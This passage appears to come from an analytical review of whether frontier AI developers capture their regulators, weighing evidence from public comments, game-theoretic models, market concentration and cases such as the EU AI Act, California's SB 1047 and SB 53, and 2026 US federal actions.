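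The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how often they cited their own work. They had also expected businesses to do this more, as an earlier study had found for the food industry. Thirty-eight commenters, 5% of the total, made 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

This evidence against information capture covers only public comments. A developer that describes its own unpublished tests gives officials valuable information without citing anything. Businesses that can arrange a private meeting also have little reason to put their best material where competitors can read it. The business category covers companies of every kind, so the study can't show how the five frontier developers behave.

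Tran and colleagues also couldn't measure what the comments achieved, because many of the proposals haven't led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules on all subjects, issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a public comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. Other research cited by Tran and colleagues finds that businesses have more influence on final rules than other commenters do. Comments therefore sometimes matter, but an agency that quotes a company's comment at length may still not act on it.

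### Moves in a game between companies and governments

Companies can also choose where and how to operate. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) model this as a game in *AI regulation*. In their ProMarket version, a government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company decides whether to comply or evade. The government then decides whether to enforce the rule harder or tolerate the evasion, after which a company may leave the market.

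Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year in a country, and complying with a new AI law would cost it $100 million. Evading the law carries a one-in-five chance of a $300 million fine, an expected cost of $60 million, so a company that cares only about money will evade. If the regulator hires more inspectors and raises the chance of a fine to one in two, the expected cost of evading rises to $150 million and the company complies. It would leave the country only if complying and evading both cost more than the $500 million it earns there.

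The government can't see these figures, so a company may threaten to leave even if compliance would cost it little. The government has more to fear from this threat when the country has few other suppliers. If one of five frontier developers threatens to leave, the government can wait to see whether the other four stay, but it would have to take a threat from the country's only developer seriously.

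National governments compete for investment, and companies play them off against each other. Lancieri and his co-authors describe four possible results: countries keep different rules and live with some evasion, they harmonise their rules, one strict jurisdiction sets the standard for everyone, or each country demands its own separate products. Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after an EU law is an example of one jurisdiction setting the standard. For AI, they expected countries to insist on their own rules where the stakes are highest and to cooperate only selectively.

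This framework is better at organising events than explaining them, because it can fit almost any outcome. A country without AI rules might have a captured government, but the authors acknowledge that its government might instead think that the harms are small or that enforcement would cost too much. They assert that Mistral partly captured European regulators and that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, but the game can't confirm either claim.

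A company can also escape a rule by changing its technology. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow this idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how designers of file-sharing networks tried to work around copyright law. Yew and Judge distinguish techniques that help a company avoid existing law from techniques that help it argue for a different law.

Federated learning is an example of avoidance. It trains a model on data that stays on people's own devices, which protects their privacy. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that techniques like this would make it hard to show compliance with the draft AI Act's rules on datasets, or to give officials direct access to the data. Both effects were real, and a company that mentions only the privacy benefit leaves out information officials need.

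Developers use their argument about safety tests to try to change the law. They present their tests as rigorous enough for their own safety frameworks, but describe the science of testing as too young for detailed legislation. Yew and Judge see a loop in which more research makes the voluntary frameworks look more credible, while the need for more research remains a reason to delay binding rules.

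The two claims are compatible, however. A company can sensibly take extra care because of a test with many false alarms, even if the result would be a poor reason for a state to fine it. The important question is whether a company accepts binding rules as the science improves. Anthropic's 2024 letter on California's SB 1047 is one of Yew and Judge's main examples. Two years later, the company proposed compulsory outside testing, with fines or bans for developers that failed, which counts against the idea that it only wanted delay.

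Yew and Judge also note that Google asked for the AI Act to exclude open-source software, and that the final Act exempts much of it. Universities and small developers had reasons to want the same exemption, so it doesn't show whether Google's request mattered. Yew and Judge work from companies' public documents, which can show what a company argued but not why, or whether it persuaded officials. They don't claim that the safety techniques fail.

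### Can a small group organise better?

*Law Proofing the Future* lists three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, better information than the regulator has, and concentrated resources. Frontier AI meets all three, which makes it hard to tell how much concentration alone matters. Concentration could give companies influence in four ways. A small group may organise more easily, hold most of the expertise, be protected from competitors by high costs, or become too important for governments to confront. None of the studies compares frontier AI with a less concentrated industry, so the evidence on each of the four has to come from the details of particular cases.

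The White House accord took only about a week from first conversation to signature, which is good evidence that the leading companies can organise quickly. One of Wei's interviewees, from a technical research organisation, called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments so often defer to it. Other interviewees said that large companies may dominate the trade associations that announce such a consensus.

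But Olson's argument about small groups depends on the members sharing an interest, and frontier developers often don't. They have disagreed about the AI Act's top tier, federal preemption and a supervised testing body.

Concentration may even make open disagreement more damaging to an industry's case against a law. If one of 200 companies supports a safety law, legislators can dismiss it as an exception. When Anthropic supported SB 53, opponents could no longer say that every leading developer found such a law unworkable.

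The companies seem to organise best around undemanding agreements, such as the White House accord. They split on harder questions. Even when they broadly agreed, they didn't always get what they wanted, as the defeat of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws showed.

### Do they hold the expertise regulators need?

Developers know things about their own models that officials don't. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared arguing with them to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Officials who can't produce rival figures will feel they are losing the argument, even when the real question is how much risk the public should accept.

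Outside experts are also less independent than their job titles suggest. An AI ethics researcher described asking a small group at an academic conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had. This is only one anecdote, and people who have worked at a company may be better able to criticise it because they know it. But it fits a wider pattern in which researchers need computing power and jobs, and a few companies supply much of both.

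People move from government to industry as well. A senior aide to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's 2023 forums on AI. Nobody has shown that the aide arranged the second seat or that the extra seat changed anything, though it looks like influence.

The results on public comments are evidence against this route to capture, but they cover only the channel where companies have least to gain. The state laws are stronger evidence. Illinois legislators required audits even though trade groups had warned them about untested auditors. Legislators who lack expertise will find it hard to write a good technical test, but they can still require an independent party to carry one out.

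Concentration may also not make the expertise problem worse. If 50 companies trained frontier models, officials would still lack access to the models. Several competitors are better than one because officials can hear one company criticise another's proposal, as Anthropic did with the Illinois liability shield. The danger is greatest when all the experts share an interest, such as keeping inspectors away from their internal models.

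### Do high costs protect them?

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the economics of AI favor concentration. Training a leading model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs very little. As a company gains customers, it spreads the training cost over more of them and its average cost falls. In the extreme case, one company could supply the whole market more cheaply than two, which economists call a natural monopoly. Scarce data, chips and skilled staff make it even harder for new companies to enter.

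Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and $1 a month to serve to each customer. To recover the training cost in a year and break even, a developer with 500 million customers must charge each about $1.83 a month, while one with 50 million must charge about $9.33. The smaller developer needs a better product, a niche market or a patient investor to survive.

Vipra and Korinek list regulatory capture among the possible results of a market like this, because companies protected from competition can afford to spend their profits on politics. But high costs weaken one motive for capture, since companies in an industry that is already hard to enter have less need for a government to keep newcomers out. An economist at a think tank told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another expert said that AI companies weren't yet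 trying to build such barriers because they hadn't turned their models into successful products. That reason no longer applies, because the leading developers now sell AI on a very large scale.

The natural monopoly hasn't appeared either. In mid-2023 Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear market leader, with Google DeepMind and Anthropic behind it and Meta among the open-source challengers. By 2026 all of these and xAI were building models at or near the frontier, and open-weight developers were some months behind. High costs keep the group small but haven't protected its members from competition with each other or with close followers. A developer worried about cheaper open models could still gain from a rule that those models can't meet, so developers probably have a stronger motive to seek capture to hold back close followers than to keep out start-ups.

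Concentration may also make AI development safer, a benefit that most writing on capture leaves out. Vipra and Korinek argue that companies in fierce competition may release models sooner and spend less on safety, while a company with few rivals bears more of the cost of an accident itself. Breaking up the leading developers to reduce their political influence could therefore make AI development more dangerous. They suggest regulating the most advanced models somewhat like public utilities, with quality and safety standards and fair access for customers. That could work, but it may also invite capture, since the theory of capture grew largely out of experience with railways and other industries that governments regulated this way.

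### Do governments depend on them?

Governments want AI for defence, economic growth and use in their own offices, and companies often remind them of this. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that lobbyists regularly invoked an arms race with China. In the news articles that Birhane and colleagues coded, officials who adopted the industry's framing of an issue did so most often in arguments about competitiveness (eight articles). A minister may talk about competitiveness because a company persuaded her, or because she was elected to create jobs.

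Mistral's influence on the AI Act is the clearest case of this route, and it shows that a company doesn't need to be large to use it. The relevant concentration was at the national level, where a start-up could matter a great deal to a government with few other candidates to compete with American companies.

The freeze on Anthropic's models in June 2026 is the strongest evidence that governments can act against companies they need. The models were among the country's best, but Anthropic had to negotiate from a weak position to get the freeze lifted.

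A government that depends on a technology can have a reason to control it. If it expects the technology to decide wars, it will want to know who has access to it, and it will be more willing to use emergency powers than it would be for an ordinary product. The companies also depend on governments for contracts, permission to export and electricity for data centres.

The freeze doesn't rule out capture, because officials acted against one company over one kind of danger while the administration continued to resist general rules for the industry. If a competitor had asked for the freeze, it might itself have been an example of industry influence, but nobody has produced evidence that one did.

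### What would establish capture

The main AI cases meet different parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

| Case | Is there an agreed public-interest standard? | Did policy move towards the industry? | Did companies try? | Did their efforts cause the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No; the starting draft is in dispute | Yes from Parliament's 2023 text, no from the Commission's 2021 proposal | Yes, with papers and proposed wording | Probably in part, through France and Germany |
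| California, SB 1047 to SB 53 | No; experts disagreed about testing rules | Yes, on liability and audits | Yes, in public letters | Probably in part; legislators adopted several of Anthropic's requests |
| Federal moratorium on state laws, 2025 | No | No; the Senate removed it | Yes | The effort failed |
| White House accord, 2026 | Perhaps the June order on government testing | Somewhat | Yes; Zuckerberg drafted it | Unclear, since Trump already opposed regulation |
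| Federal review of models, August 2026 | Perhaps the same order | Unknown, because the text is secret | Yes, at least on the length of early access | Unknown |

There is plenty of evidence that companies try to influence rules, but almost none that their efforts harm the public. For example, nobody has compared how many dangerous incidents occurred under a weakened law with how many would have occurred under the original. That comparison may never be possible for catastrophes that haven't happened, and researchers will have to argue about expected risk instead.

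It is easier to study whether lobbying changed a bill than whether the change caused harm. Suppose a bill contains 40 duties and developers privately ask legislators to weaken 20 of them. Legislators then weaken 12 of those 20, but only four of the 20 that no developer mentioned. If the two groups of duties were otherwise alike, lobbying could explain about eight of the changes. But the groups may differ, because companies might complain most about badly drafted duties that legislators would have fixed anyway. A researcher would therefore want to know when each request arrived, who else made it and what reasons the legislators gave at the time.

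Anyone doing this for AI would soon run out of documents, because lobbying filings and standards committees reveal little about what each company asked for.

A fair test for capture would also look at interests other than those of AI developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies, any of which might try to capture an AI regulator to hold the technology back. A rule that AI developers oppose could serve one of these groups and still leave the public worse off.

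Accusations of capture are also a lobbying tool. Wei and colleagues doubt that some companies are sincere when they accuse others of capture, and cite research showing that such claims helped justify deregulating ride-hailing in Boston. In AI, the accusations come from safety campaigners who want stricter laws, free-market groups that want fewer laws, and companies such as Mistral and Cohere that compete with the companies being accused. All of them would be more convincing if they named the clause that changed, the company that asked for the change and the people it harmed.
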